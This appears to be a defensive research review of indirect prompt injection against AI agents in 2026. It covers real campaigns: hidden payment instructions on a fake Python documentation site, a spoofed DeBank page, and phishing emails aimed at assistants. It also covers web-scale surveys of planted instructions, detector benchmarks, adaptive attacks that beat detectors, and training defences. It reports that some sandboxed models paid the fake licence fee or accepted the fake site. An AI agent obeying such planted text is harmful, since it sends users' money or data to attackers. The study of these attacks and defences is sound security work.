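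A different weakness in coding agents became public in August 2026. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* covers research into llms.txt files, which site owners publish to guide AI models. The researchers found that these files on 120 domains referred to things nobody had claimed, so a criminal could claim them and supply malware to any agent that followed the file. No criminal use has been confirmed. The text may have been honest when the site owner wrote it, so checking its author would not have helped.

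### The campaigns of 2026

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security company Zscaler, describes the payment pages that made news in July. One website posed as documentation for Python software. Its creators packed it with search terms so that agents looking for the software would find it. They also hid an instruction for agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, payable by card or in cryptocurrency. They put the instruction both in the structured data for search engines and in a block positioned off the screen, so an extractor that dropped one might still keep the other.

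Zscaler found the site in the wild, along with ten code repositories that linked to it and similar sites. It did not confirm any losses. The cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but for larger amounts than the page requested, which suggests they came from earlier scams. Some victims may have paid by card, but Zscaler does not report on card payments.

To test whether the page could work, Zscaler built its own agent with a payment tool and ran it in a sandbox with 26 models. Four of them made the payment: two versions of Llama 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Zscaler calls the results evidence of "measurable real-world impact", but no real money moved. The agent had no spending limit, though a limit might not have helped. In SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, a Zscaler director says the sums may be small so that they stay within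 such limits.

The same research covers a fake version of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text described the fake as the authoritative address. This was also a real attempt with no confirmed loss. When Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other web pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. Models were also more likely to accept the false refund window when the genuine source was missing.

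The reports of criminal tools that summer trace back to the Proofpoint research, published at the end of July. Sellers on closed forums were offering tools that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions, from about $150 a month. One sample PDF contained an instruction to send every spreadsheet to an outside address, but it was in a part of the file that an agent might not read. A scan of that file on VirusTotal, which runs many antivirus products at once, found nothing wrong.

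Proofpoint saw the tools and their advertisements, and called the methods experimental. It had not seen the hidden-email technique in regular or large-scale use. The evidence shows that someone expects to sell the tools, but it includes no identified victim or completed attack.

In October, the security company Barracuda described phishing emails aimed at both people and their AI assistants. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that one email looked like internal correspondence and had a password-protected attachment for the person to open. If the person overlooked the email, hidden text could lead the assistant to present it as urgent in a summary. Because the attack requires only a misleading summary, a check on tool calls would not stop it.

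These emails were real attack attempts. Barracuda did not say how widespread they were, and Mascellino's account includes no confirmed loss. The account also describes an invoice email with a hidden block meant to add a false task to change a supplier's payment details to the assistant's summary.

### How many web pages contain planted instructions?

Khodayari and colleagues made the most detailed public count. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 collection by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They found 27,860 matches for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. A partly manual review left 12,075 matches on 9,676 pages. The discarded matches were mostly from tutorials, code samples and articles about prompt injection, which a simple keyword screen would also have blocked.

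That is about one page in 124,000. Counted by host, it is 285 out of 24.8 million, or about one in 87,000. Page and host counts can differ widely because one owner can put the same line on every page of a site. In the wider dataset, which adds results from two other search services, a request for a story on some topic appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts.

Most of these instructions had purposes other than theft. Site owners had placed 81% of the Common Crawl instructions on their own sites. Across the wider dataset of 15,387 instructions, about 4,000 were meant to protect content from AI systems, 3,000 to identify bots and 1,500 to manipulate somebody's reputation. Visitors' comments and posts on other people's sites, the nearest equivalent to a hostile support ticket, accounted for 220 instructions, or 1.8% of those from Common Crawl.

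In April 2026, Google published the results of a similar search that used pattern matching, then its Gemini model, then human review. It found mainly pranks, attempts to promote a business, notes for AI summaries and attempts to keep agents away. One site sent AI readers to a page that never finished loading. The search also found a few attempts to steal data or delete files, most of which looked like experiments by individuals.

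Google's malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The post gives no totals, so the increase could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Common Crawl's monthly snapshots range from two to three billion pages, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for the difference in size.

Serious attacks were a small part of what each search found, but the two searches are not independent, because both used Common Crawl and began with familiar phrases. Both could easily miss an instruction worded like the EchoLeak email, which never mentioned AI. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and everything behind a login, so neither search covers emails, calendars or support tickets. Page counts also don't measure how often agents visit those pages. One page like the fake Python site, which was designed to appear high in search results, may matter more than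 thousands that no agent opens.

Much of the evidence about criminal attacks comes from companies that sell protection against them, including Zscaler, Proofpoint and Barracuda. These companies have an interest in making the threat look large, so Proofpoint's statement that most reporting still comes from research and speculation is more credible. Incident databases can also introduce errors. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public AI incident monitor, attributes financial losses to the campaigns that Zscaler described, but Zscaler's report documents none. The entry's summary is labeled as AI-generated.

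Under-reporting has the opposite effect. A company may never notice a $3 payment, and one that does has little reason to announce it. The Cline theft became public partly because the thief published an altered program where anyone could download it. Outsiders would have had much less to find if a thief had only copied a mailbox.

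## How well do detectors find injected instructions in tool outputs?

The support assistant's harness can run a detector on every tool output before the model reads it. If the detector flags a ticket, the harness drops the ticket or stops and calls a member of staff. This defence is easy to add because neither the model nor the tools have to change.

A detector can't flag every instruction, because some are legitimate. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) points out that some tool outputs contain instructions the agent needs, such as a message that asks for a code from the user's inbox. A customer who writes "please refund my kettle" is also giving an instruction, one the assistant is meant to handle. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) defines an injection as text that asks the agent for something its user did not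 request. By that definition, the same sentence can be harmless in one task and an attack in another, and a detector that sees only the tool output can't reliably tell which it is.

### A classifier, a judge and a probe

The most common detector is a small classifier, a model trained only to label text. Meta's free Prompt Guard 2 is typical. It comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters, and labels each text benign or malicious. It can process only 512 tokens at a time, so the harness has to split a long web page and scan the pieces separately. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, the classifier looks for explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not they would do harm or are likely to work. The first Prompt Guard also had a label for text that might lead a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it after finding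 the category too broad to be useful.

The second kind of detector is a judge, a general-purpose model that reads the tool output together with the user's request. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, asked two such models whether the output tried to get the assistant to do something the user had not asked for. The score was P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)), where P is the probability the model gave to each word as the start of its answer. Because a judge's input includes the request, it can in principle distinguish a refund that staff asked for from one that only the ticket mentions.

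A probe looks for injections in the internal state of the agent's own model instead of in the text. As the model processes its context, each layer produces a list of numbers, h. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, plus a constant: z = w · h + b. A high z means that the latest tool output probably contains an injection. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on eight open models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters, using h from just before each model began its reply. Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic runs probes on tool outputs in many of its products.

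Detectors differ widely in speed. Meta measured 92 milliseconds per 512 tokens for the larger Prompt Guard 2 model and 19 for the smaller one, on an A100 graphics processor. Kale and Vishwanath reported about one second per output for a judge. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) measured up to 3.7 seconds for larger safety classifiers and 7.88 seconds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it reasoned before giving a verdict. At these speeds, screening ten short tool outputs would take about one second with the larger Prompt Guard 2, ten with Kale and Vishwanath's judge and 79 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet reasoning first.

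A probe adds almost no computation because the model computes the activations h anyway, but a company that rents its model through an online service usually can't read them. Dong and colleagues found that a probe on the small Qwen3-8B model could also screen text from other models' runs, about as well as those models' own probes did. A company could therefore run a small open model alongside a rented one, but it would have to pay to run the extra model.

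### Testing detectors on the text that agents read

Developers usually compare detectors by their scores on public collections of attacks. Liu used fifteen detectors, two judges and three benchmarks to test whether those scores predict how a detector will perform inside an agent.

AgentDojo simulates an agent that works with a bank account, an office workspace, a travel site and a Slack chat. For every task, it includes the sequence of tool calls that solves it. Liu ran those calls without a language model and recorded 339 outputs, all certain to be harmless because nobody had planted anything. Liu then put attacks in the places an outsider could write to, ran the same calls again, and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. Liu had first tried searching each output for the planted words, but AgentDojo reformats long strings, so the search labelled every output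 carrying one of the attacks as harmless.

The second benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, and its 675 tasks produced 1,533 harmless outputs. It contains no injections, so Liu added some to product names, which sellers would write on a real marketplace. The third benchmark, BIPIA, plants attacks in emails, tables and answers to programming questions. These are ordinary documents, whereas an agent's tools often return database records full of field names and brackets.

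The table shows nine of the seventeen systems, with all figures in percent. The first two columns show the share of harmless tasks each system would interrupt at its default threshold if a single flagged output stopped the task. For the other three columns, Liu set each system's threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate on the relevant benchmark.

| System | Harmless tasks stopped, AgentDojo | Harmless tasks stopped, τ-bench | Injections caught, AgentDojo | Injections caught, τ-bench | Injections caught, BIPIA |
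|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 59.8 | 20.9 | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 69.1 | 80.3 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 0.7 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 2.1 | 0.0 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| Prismor | 17.5 | 67.7 | 72.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| Sheltron | 28.9 | 6.7 | 20.1 | 95.2 | 57.2 |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1 | 0.0 | 73.8 | 90.8 | 3.5 |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0 | 1.6 | 82.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 |
| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | – | 9.0 | 57.4 | 54.3 | 14.9 |
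| Judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | – | 9.6 | 55.3 | 78.3 | 8.3 |

A team that relied on BIPIA would choose PIGuard, which caught 95.1% of the injections in that benchmark but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks, with 82.2% and 100.0%, but caught only 37.7% on BIPIA. Meta reports that the larger Prompt Guard 2 catches 97.5% of attacks at the same false-positive rate, in a test that used jailbreaks typed directly by users. Liu's three results are all well below that figure.

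Four of the fifteen detectors would stop more than half of AgentDojo's harmless tasks, and three would do so on τ-bench. In one banking task, the user wants to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a short message confirming the change, and PIGuard gives that message the highest possible injection score.

PIGuard's 2.1% detection rate is low partly because the threshold was strict. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught 73% of the AgentDojo injections but also flagged 20% of the harmless outputs. When Liu raised the threshold until it flagged only 1% of the harmless outputs, it missed nearly all the injections. PIGuard's AUROC on AgentDojo is 83%, which means it scores a random injected output higher than a random harmless one 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Many papers report only AUROC, which reveals little about the few harmless outputs with the highest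 scores, and those outputs determine where a strict threshold has to be.

Detectors' rankings were much more consistent across benchmarks for false-positive rates than for injections caught. Liu compared the rankings using Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Between the two agent benchmarks, the coefficient was 0.67 for false-positive rates and 0.28 for injections caught. Between AgentDojo and BIPIA, it was 0.01 for injections caught. How often a detector flagged ordinary prose was also a poor predictor of how often it flagged tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs.

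The layout of a tool output accounts for some of these false alarms. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's records and left only the values, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught no fewer injections. This change is easy to make, but PIGuard still caught only 3% of injections at a 1% false-positive rate.

### What the detectors had already seen

Liu searched PIGuard's published training data for text from the benchmarks and found 1,116 BIPIA inputs, complete with the surrounding emails, tables and code. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half, and the 95.1% comes from the test half alone. Liu found 65 of the 75 text attacks from the training half in PIGuard's data and none from the test half, so PIGuard's developers did nothing improper. But the two halves come from the same source, and BIPIA inserts them into the same kinds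 of documents, so PIGuard was trained on material very similar to the test.

The audit also compares how well PIGuard detects attacks in tool outputs when their wording was in its training data and when it wasn't. Liu took the attacks for τ-bench from InjecAgent, an independent collection of 62. PIGuard's training data included 53 of them, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing one of those 53 attacks and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. Nine attacks are too few for a precise comparison, but there is no sign that training on the wording helped.

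Horizon-Labs also publishes its sources, and its training data includes injections planted in documents and tool responses. Liu searched that data for attacks from the three tests and found none, but the search could only find exact copies and would have missed paraphrases. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs that resemble its training inputs in form. The evidence for this is good but comes from only two detectors, because the other developers don't publish enough to check. Wolf Defender's score on AgentDojo is harder to interpret because its developers report results on a benchmark made from AgentDojo's attacks and keep their training data private.

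Prompt Guard 2 fits the pattern even though its documentation mentions no training on tool outputs. It looks for text that openly tells the model to ignore its instructions. Many of AgentDojo's attacks contain such text, but BIPIA's seldom do. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* advises developers to train the classifier further on data from their own application, which the support company could do with its old tickets.

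Probes can also learn to recognise which dataset a prompt came from instead of whether it is an attack. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 on new examples from the same datasets, but only 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn and tested the probe on it. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 points. One reason is that many of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a probe can classify their examples correctly by recognising the dataset. Results on a single dataset could also vary widely between models. The probe on Llama caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks, while the one on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

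Dong and colleagues tried to rule out shortcuts by testing their probes on attacks, tasks and developer instructions that were not in the training data. The best probe for each model still had an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.98. Kale and Vishwanath showed that this precaution is not enough, because the training and test data can contain the same shortcut. In AgentDojo, injections arrive at predictable points in a run and make the tool output longer. A formula using four numbers for position in the conversation and three for text lengths had an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.98, without using the text's content or the model's activations.

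Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with a "clean twin", the same moment in the same task with no injection. At the default threshold, the usual kind of probe flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins across six models. It also flagged 98% of harmless notices with the same layout as an attack. When they added both kinds of harmless case to the training data and switched to a slightly different classifier, the rates fell to 17% and 11%.

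Those figures come from the four applications used to train the probes. In new applications, the improved probe raised even fewer false alarms but caught only 58% of attacks written in plain text, compared with 95% for the usual probe. A company that adds a new tool may therefore need to retrain its probe.

### Injections that nearly every detector misses

BIPIA sorts its attacks by goal, and the hardest to catch are instructions to do an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard, which had been trained on BIPIA, caught 93% of these. The first version of Prompt Guard caught 39%, and no other detector or judge caught more than 20%. The Qwen judge caught only 1% of the attacks that change how the model answers the user's own question, such as by making it write the answer backwards.

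Part of the reason is that Liu's prompt asked the judges about actions and tasks and told them to ignore ordinary requests between people. Liu tried only one wording. Fomin tried four with a Llama judge on indirect injections, and the detection rate ranged from 11% to 93%. The wording that reached 93% also flagged 91% of BIPIA's harmless emails, so it was useless in practice. Both studies used small judges that newer models have long surpassed. A stronger judge might do better, but it would also need a precise definition of an injection.

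These misses matter even when the injected request is harmless, such as asking a support assistant to write a poem in the middle of a ticket, because the detector may also miss a harmful request that uses the same polite wording. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, add that several innocent-looking steps can do serious damage together. For example, listing a folder, encrypting its files and deleting the originals are each routine, but in that order they amount to a ransomware attack.

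Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, found a similar divide with prompt-shield, a much simpler tool that searches for known phrases. It caught about 92% of attacks that openly override the model's instructions and 35–45% of subtler ones that contain no such phrase. Munirathinam develops prompt-shield, but the 8,276 test attacks came from three outside collections not used in its design.

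A ticket with a false refund window contains no instruction at all, so finding it is a job for the corpus filters covered earlier.

### Why most alarms are false

As in the earlier example of 10,000 tickets, most alarms are false when attacks are rare. If p is the share of outputs that contain an injection, then

share of alarms that are real = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

On AgentDojo, the Horizon-Labs detector has a true-positive rate of 82.2% at a false-positive rate of 1%. If the company got the same rates and 1 in 1,000 of its tool outputs contained an injected instruction, the detector would correctly flag about 82 outputs in every 100,000 and wrongly flag 999, so about 8% of its alarms would be real.

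If 1 output in 100 were injected, 45% of the alarms would be real. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on only one page in 124,000 on the open web. At that rate, about one alarm in 1,500 would be real. Their keyword search must have missed some injections, but the true rate would reach 1 in 1,000 only if the search had missed more than 99% of them.

If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs and its errors are independent, a task with ten harmless outputs has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Independence is roughly the right assumption for the tasks in Liu's study. AgentDojo's tasks averaged 3.5 outputs, and ProtectAI v2 and PIGuard each flagged about 30% of the harmless ones. If those errors were independent, they would stop about 71% of tasks of that length. ProtectAI v2 stopped 69% and PIGuard 60%, so PIGuard's errors may have clustered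 somewhat in the same tasks.

At 1 injection in 1,000, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.08% for half the alarms to be real. Some detectors may already be that good at their default thresholds. Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of τ-bench's 1,533 harmless outputs, and Horizon-Labs flagged none of AgentDojo's 339. But these samples are too small to confirm such a low rate, since the results are compatible with true rates of up to about 0.2% and 0.9%, respectively. The support company could get a better estimate by running a detector on tens of thousands of its own old tickets, which would take no more than an hour or two on a graphics processor. Staff would have to read whatever it flagged, since old tickets may contain real attacks.

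False alarms do less harm if an alarm doesn't stop the task. Many systems run a fast detector first and send only the outputs it flags to a slower second check. In the example above, a million outputs would produce about 10,800 alarms. At one second per output, the second check would take three hours, compared with 278 hours for all million outputs. It can clear harmless tickets, but the 18% of injections that the first detector missed never reach it.

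A better first detector can greatly reduce the number of outputs sent to the second check. Kale and Vishwanath assumed that 1 output in 100 carried an attack. At the default threshold, the usual probe sent 315,000 of every million outputs to the second check, which took 88 hours. Their improved probe sent 74,000, which took 21 hours. With a stricter threshold, both probes sent far fewer. When the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary outputs in the training applications, the improved probe caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 79% for the usual probe. Most of that gain came from changing the classifier, which alone raised the median to 91%.

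A detector's alarm can also trigger a warning to the model instead of a block. Dong and colleagues noticed that models often carried out an injection even when a probe could detect it from their activations. When the probe's score was high, they inserted a short passage about injections at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. On difficult AgentDojo settings, the attack success rate fell from 34.6% to 0% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B. After a false alarm, the agent still has the tool output and can usually finish the task.

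### When the attacker knows about the detector

Liu used only fixed attacks and describes the detection rates as upper bounds. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Attack success rates were near zero in the original evaluations of most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

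Four of the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested were detectors. Their automated attack succeeded over 90% of the time against ProtectAI's detector, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. People in a public contest with more than 500 participants also beat all four. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary business notes, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also flag a lot of harmless text. PIGuard may have done slightly better because it is stricter, since it flags many harmless outputs.

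The test conditions favoured the attacker. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten, not how much effort it would take, so they gave the automated attack a large computing budget and the detector's score after every attempt. Someone who files a support ticket sees no score and may never learn whether the assistant acted on the ticket. But several of these detectors are free to download, so an attacker who guesses which one the company uses can practise on a private copy.

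Munirathinam's small test suggests that combining detectors may help a little. Attacks designed against one of prompt-shield's detectors reduced that detector's detection rate from 100% to 0%, but the full set of detectors caught all 20 attacks. The attacks targeted only one detector, so the result doesn't contradict Nasr and colleagues' findings.

These studies did not seriously test probes against attackers trying to evade them. Dong and colleagues used an automated attacker that rewrote injections until they fooled the agent, but it did not try to fool the probes. Their probes separated these injections from harmless text almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 on two models. Kale and Vishwanath cite work in which attackers optimised text to make a model's activations look harmless, but they did not test their own probe against this attack.

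Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the newest adaptive test in November 2026. It tested the models themselves, with the separate defences that normally surround Gemini switched off. Recent models resist the fixed attacks in older benchmarks, and fewer than 1% of attacks collected from a large public contest succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. A stronger automated attacker could still get the models it targeted to follow planted instructions, and it did better as the attacking model became more capable. A detector that performs well today may therefore perform worse later, without any change to it, because attackers have better tools.

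### What a beatable detector is still good for

Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are easy to deploy and can stop unsophisticated attacks. The web survey by Khodayari and colleagues suggests that most planted instructions are unsophisticated. In their sample, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions, and 99% of the instructions tried to override the model's task directly, which is what Prompt Guard 2 is trained to flag. The survey somewhat overstates the share that are unsophisticated, because the researchers searched for typical override phrases. The EchoLeak email contained no such phrases and got past Microsoft's classifier.

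Current models already ignore most crude attacks without a detector. In tests by Khodayari and colleagues, even smaller models followed the injected instructions that the researchers had collected at most 8% of the time. A detector that protects a strong model therefore prevents less harm than its detection rate suggests. Detectors are most useful for the small, cheap models that many companies use for routine work.

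Alerts are useful even when the model would have ignored the attack, because without them the company would not know that anyone had tried. Once alerted, staff can look up the account, read its other tickets and check whether the assistant has already acted on one. Meta recommends Prompt Guard for such monitoring as well as for blocking. An attacker may also set off the detector several times before finding a version that gets through. If 1 ticket in 1,000 contains an injection, staff would read about twelve harmless tickets for each real attack, which is tolerable for a company with a few thousand tickets a day but probably not for one with millions.

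## Can injected text be made harmless without being detected?

A detector will sometimes misjudge whether a ticket contains an attack. Other defences try to make a planted sentence ineffective whether or not anyone notices it. The company can pass on only the facts a task needs, mark outside text so that the model can tell it apart, or choose a model trained to ignore instructions in data.

### Passing on only the data a task needs

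The support assistant can decide on the kettle refund from an order number and the date the kettle arrived, without reading the customer's sentences. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) start from the observation that tools usually return more than an agent needs, and that the useful part tends to have a predictable format.

When the agent decides to call a tool, their main module, ParseData, prompts a language model to specify the expected data, its required format, and the logical limits on its values. After the tool returns its output, the model extracts whatever meets that specification, and the agent never receives the rest.

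Suppose the ticket contains the complaint, an order number, a date and the planted note about a refund and an email to an outside address. The specification allows only an eight-digit number and a date that isn't in the future, so the agent receives 44712093 and 2026-11-28. Neither field can hold a sentence, so the note is removed without anyone having to recognise it as an attack.

This works only if something enforces the format. Yu and colleagues leave both the extraction and the checking to a language model, which has to read the whole ticket, including the note, and could follow the note's instructions. A line of ordinary code that rejects anything except eight digits would remove that risk for the order number.

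A free-text summary is much harder to protect. If a staff member asks what the customer is complaining about, the task requires the customer's own prose. Its only format is "text", which the planted note fits as well as the complaint does. Shortening the ticket may not help either, because a competent summary would probably keep the line about a manager approving a refund, which looks like the most important fact in the ticket.

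Yu and colleagues wrote a second module, CheckTool, for long text. It gives the tool output to a language model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If not, CheckTool passes the text to the agent. Otherwise, it either returns an error or sends the text back to the model with the name of the tool and an instruction to delete whatever triggered the call. The request to email the other tickets would probably trigger a call and be removed.

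A sentence that only changes the answer triggers no tool call, so CheckTool would let a false refund window through. It could also delete honest text that triggers a call. "Please refund my kettle" might lead the model to try the refund tool, and CheckTool would then delete the customer's request. Yu and colleagues found that models sometimes removed essential information at this step, and that the model that reasoned at greatest length did so most often.

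They tested both modules on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. The table gives percentages for the most successful of their three attacks, which presents the injection as an important message.

| Model | Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | None | 61.9 | 56.3 | 26.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | ParseData, then CheckTool | 48.5 | 52.4 | 0.5 |
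| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 49.5 | 35.1 | 22.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ParseData, then CheckTool | 28.9 | 26.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 83.5 | 66.0 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | ParseData, then CheckTool | 45.4 | 47.4 | 0.1 |

Almost no attacks still succeed, but even without an attack, Qwen3-32B completed only 44 of the 97 tasks, down from 81. Few companies would accept that loss to stop attacks that may appear in one of every thousand tickets.

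ParseData alone offers a better trade-off between task completion and security, at least for a model that reasons well. When the parser could also see the conversation so far, Qwen3-32B completed 72% of tasks when there was no attack, and about 0.9% of attacks succeeded across the three types, compared with about 14% with no defence. The published averages are a quarter lower because they also count the runs without an attack. The extra context raised Qwen3-32B's completion rate but lowered Llama-3.1-70B's from 38% with the plain parser to 26%.

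All three attacks were fixed texts aimed at the agent. Nobody tried to write one for the parser, though an attacker who knew about this defence would.

### Marking text as untrusted

Marking leaves the ticket whole and labels which part of the model's context came from outside. In its simplest form, the harness puts delimiters such as « and » around each tool output, and the developer instructs the model to treat everything between them as data. An attacker who guesses the closing delimiter can include it in a ticket so that the text after it appears to be outside the data. Generating a new random delimiter for each request is therefore safer.

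Microsoft researchers named this family of methods spotlighting in 2024. Besides delimiters, it includes datamarking, which puts a special character between all the words of the untrusted text, and encoding, which converts the text into a format such as base64 that the model has to decode. Datamarking marks the whole text, so an attacker has no boundary to forge. Encoding needs a model that can decode reliably.

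Developers often compare spotlighting with sandwiching, in which the harness repeats the user's request after the tool output. Sandwiching makes the real request the last thing the model reads before it acts, but it doesn't mark any text.

Yu and colleagues tested delimiters and sandwiching on three models, and Dhouib and colleagues tested spotlighting and sandwiching on two others. The table shows attack success rates on AgentDojo in percent.

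| Model | No defence | Spotlighting | Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.5 | 23.3 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.2 | 13.2 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.8 | 25.1 | 16.9 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 39.5 | 43.9 | 34.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 11.7 | 11.4 | 6.3 |

Sandwiching did better than spotlighting on every model and cut the attack success rate by nearly half on four of the five. Spotlighting made a clear difference only on Llama, and on Gemma attacks succeeded slightly more often with it than without it. Yu and colleagues call both methods unusable at these rates. That seems right when sandwiching or delimiters are the only defence, but they did not test datamarking or encoding.

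Both methods add very little overhead, and on AgentDojo they reduce task completion only slightly. They even helped gpt-oss-120b, which completed 70% of tasks with delimiters and 69% with sandwiching, up from 62%, probably because both methods emphasize the user's request more. Sandwiching did more harm on BFCL, a test of multi-turn tool use with no attacks, where Gemma's score dropped from 57 to 33, possibly because the user's first request is no longer the right one to repeat by the fourth turn.

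Spotlighting and sandwiching were also among the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked adaptively, and neither held up.

Role tags are the same idea built into the model's input format. A harness should at least put a ticket under the tool role rather than in the developer's prompt, where Cline's harness pasted its bug-report titles. Even correct tags give only limited protection, because a passage's style influenced the model more than its tag did in tests by Ye and colleagues.

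### Training the model to ignore instructions in data

StruQ (2024) was an early attempt to teach a model this distinction. It marks the instruction and the data with reserved separators, and software strips those separators from incoming text so that nobody can forge them. The developers then fine-tune the model on examples in which the data contains a planted instruction and the correct response ignores it.

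SecAlign (2025) trains a model on two responses to each example, one that does the user's task and one that obeys the planted instruction. It uses preference optimisation to raise the probability of the first relative to the second. A later version, SecAlign++, has the original model write the responses that do the user's task, so that training changes its style less. StruQ and a SecAlign model did well against fixed attacks, but Nasr and colleagues broke both, among other defences.

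Dhouib and colleagues found that training a model to resist injected text can make it less useful even when nobody is attacking. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to change a password, and a tool reports that a verification code is needed. The original model fetches the code and finishes the task, but the defended model asks the user for the code, despite instructions to finish the task alone. During training, acting on text in a tool output had nearly always been the wrong answer, so the model seems to have learned to avoid it altogether.

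RAISED, their own method, tries to avoid this with a different training signal.

1. A frozen copy of the model writes a small practice environment, with some data, a few tools, a user request and a program that checks whether the request succeeded. Its prompt steers it towards tasks in which a tool output contains a step that the agent has to follow.
2. The frozen copy carries out the task. Software records the probabilities it gave to the possible next tokens at each point.
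3. In a separate call, the same model plays the attacker and writes injections for some of the tool outputs. It doesn't see the user's request.
4. A second, trainable copy goes through the same run, sometimes clean and sometimes with the injections added. Training moves its probabilities towards the ones recorded from the clean run.

The measure of distance in step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

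D(q ‖ p) = Σ q log(q / p),

where q is the probability that the frozen copy gave to a token after the clean text, p is the probability that the trainable copy gives it now, and the sum runs over the possible tokens. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

Suppose the model has two options, looking up the order or doing something else. The frozen copy, given the clean ticket, assigns them 90% and 10%. The trainable copy, given the ticket with the planted note, assigns them 40% and 60%. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.6) = 0.55. If training moves the trainable copy to 88% and 12%, the divergence falls to 0.002. The trainable copy has then learned to act as if the note weren't there. Nothing in this training rewards it for ignoring the rest of the ticket, because that text was in both versions.

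The clean runs keep the model's general behaviour close to the original's. On 500 harmless questions, a model trained this way had the same most likely next token as the original 99.3% of the time. Its divergence from the original was 44 times lower than after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data and 29 times lower than after preference optimisation.

The table shows the AgentDojo results in percent, with the detector Prompt Guard 2 for comparison.

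| Model | Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | None | 84.5 | 64.0 | 39.5 |
| Gemma-4-12B | Prompt Guard 2 | 84.5 | 42.9 | 16.1 |
| Gemma-4-12B | SecAlign++ | 77.3 | 74.8 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-4-12B | RAISED | 83.5 | 80.5 | 1.0 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | None | 48.5 | 39.9 | 11.7 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | Prompt Guard 2 | 49.5 | 35.2 | 5.7 |
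| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | SecAlign++ | 50.2 | 47.7 | 4.0 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | RAISED | 50.2 | 46.4 | 0.5 |

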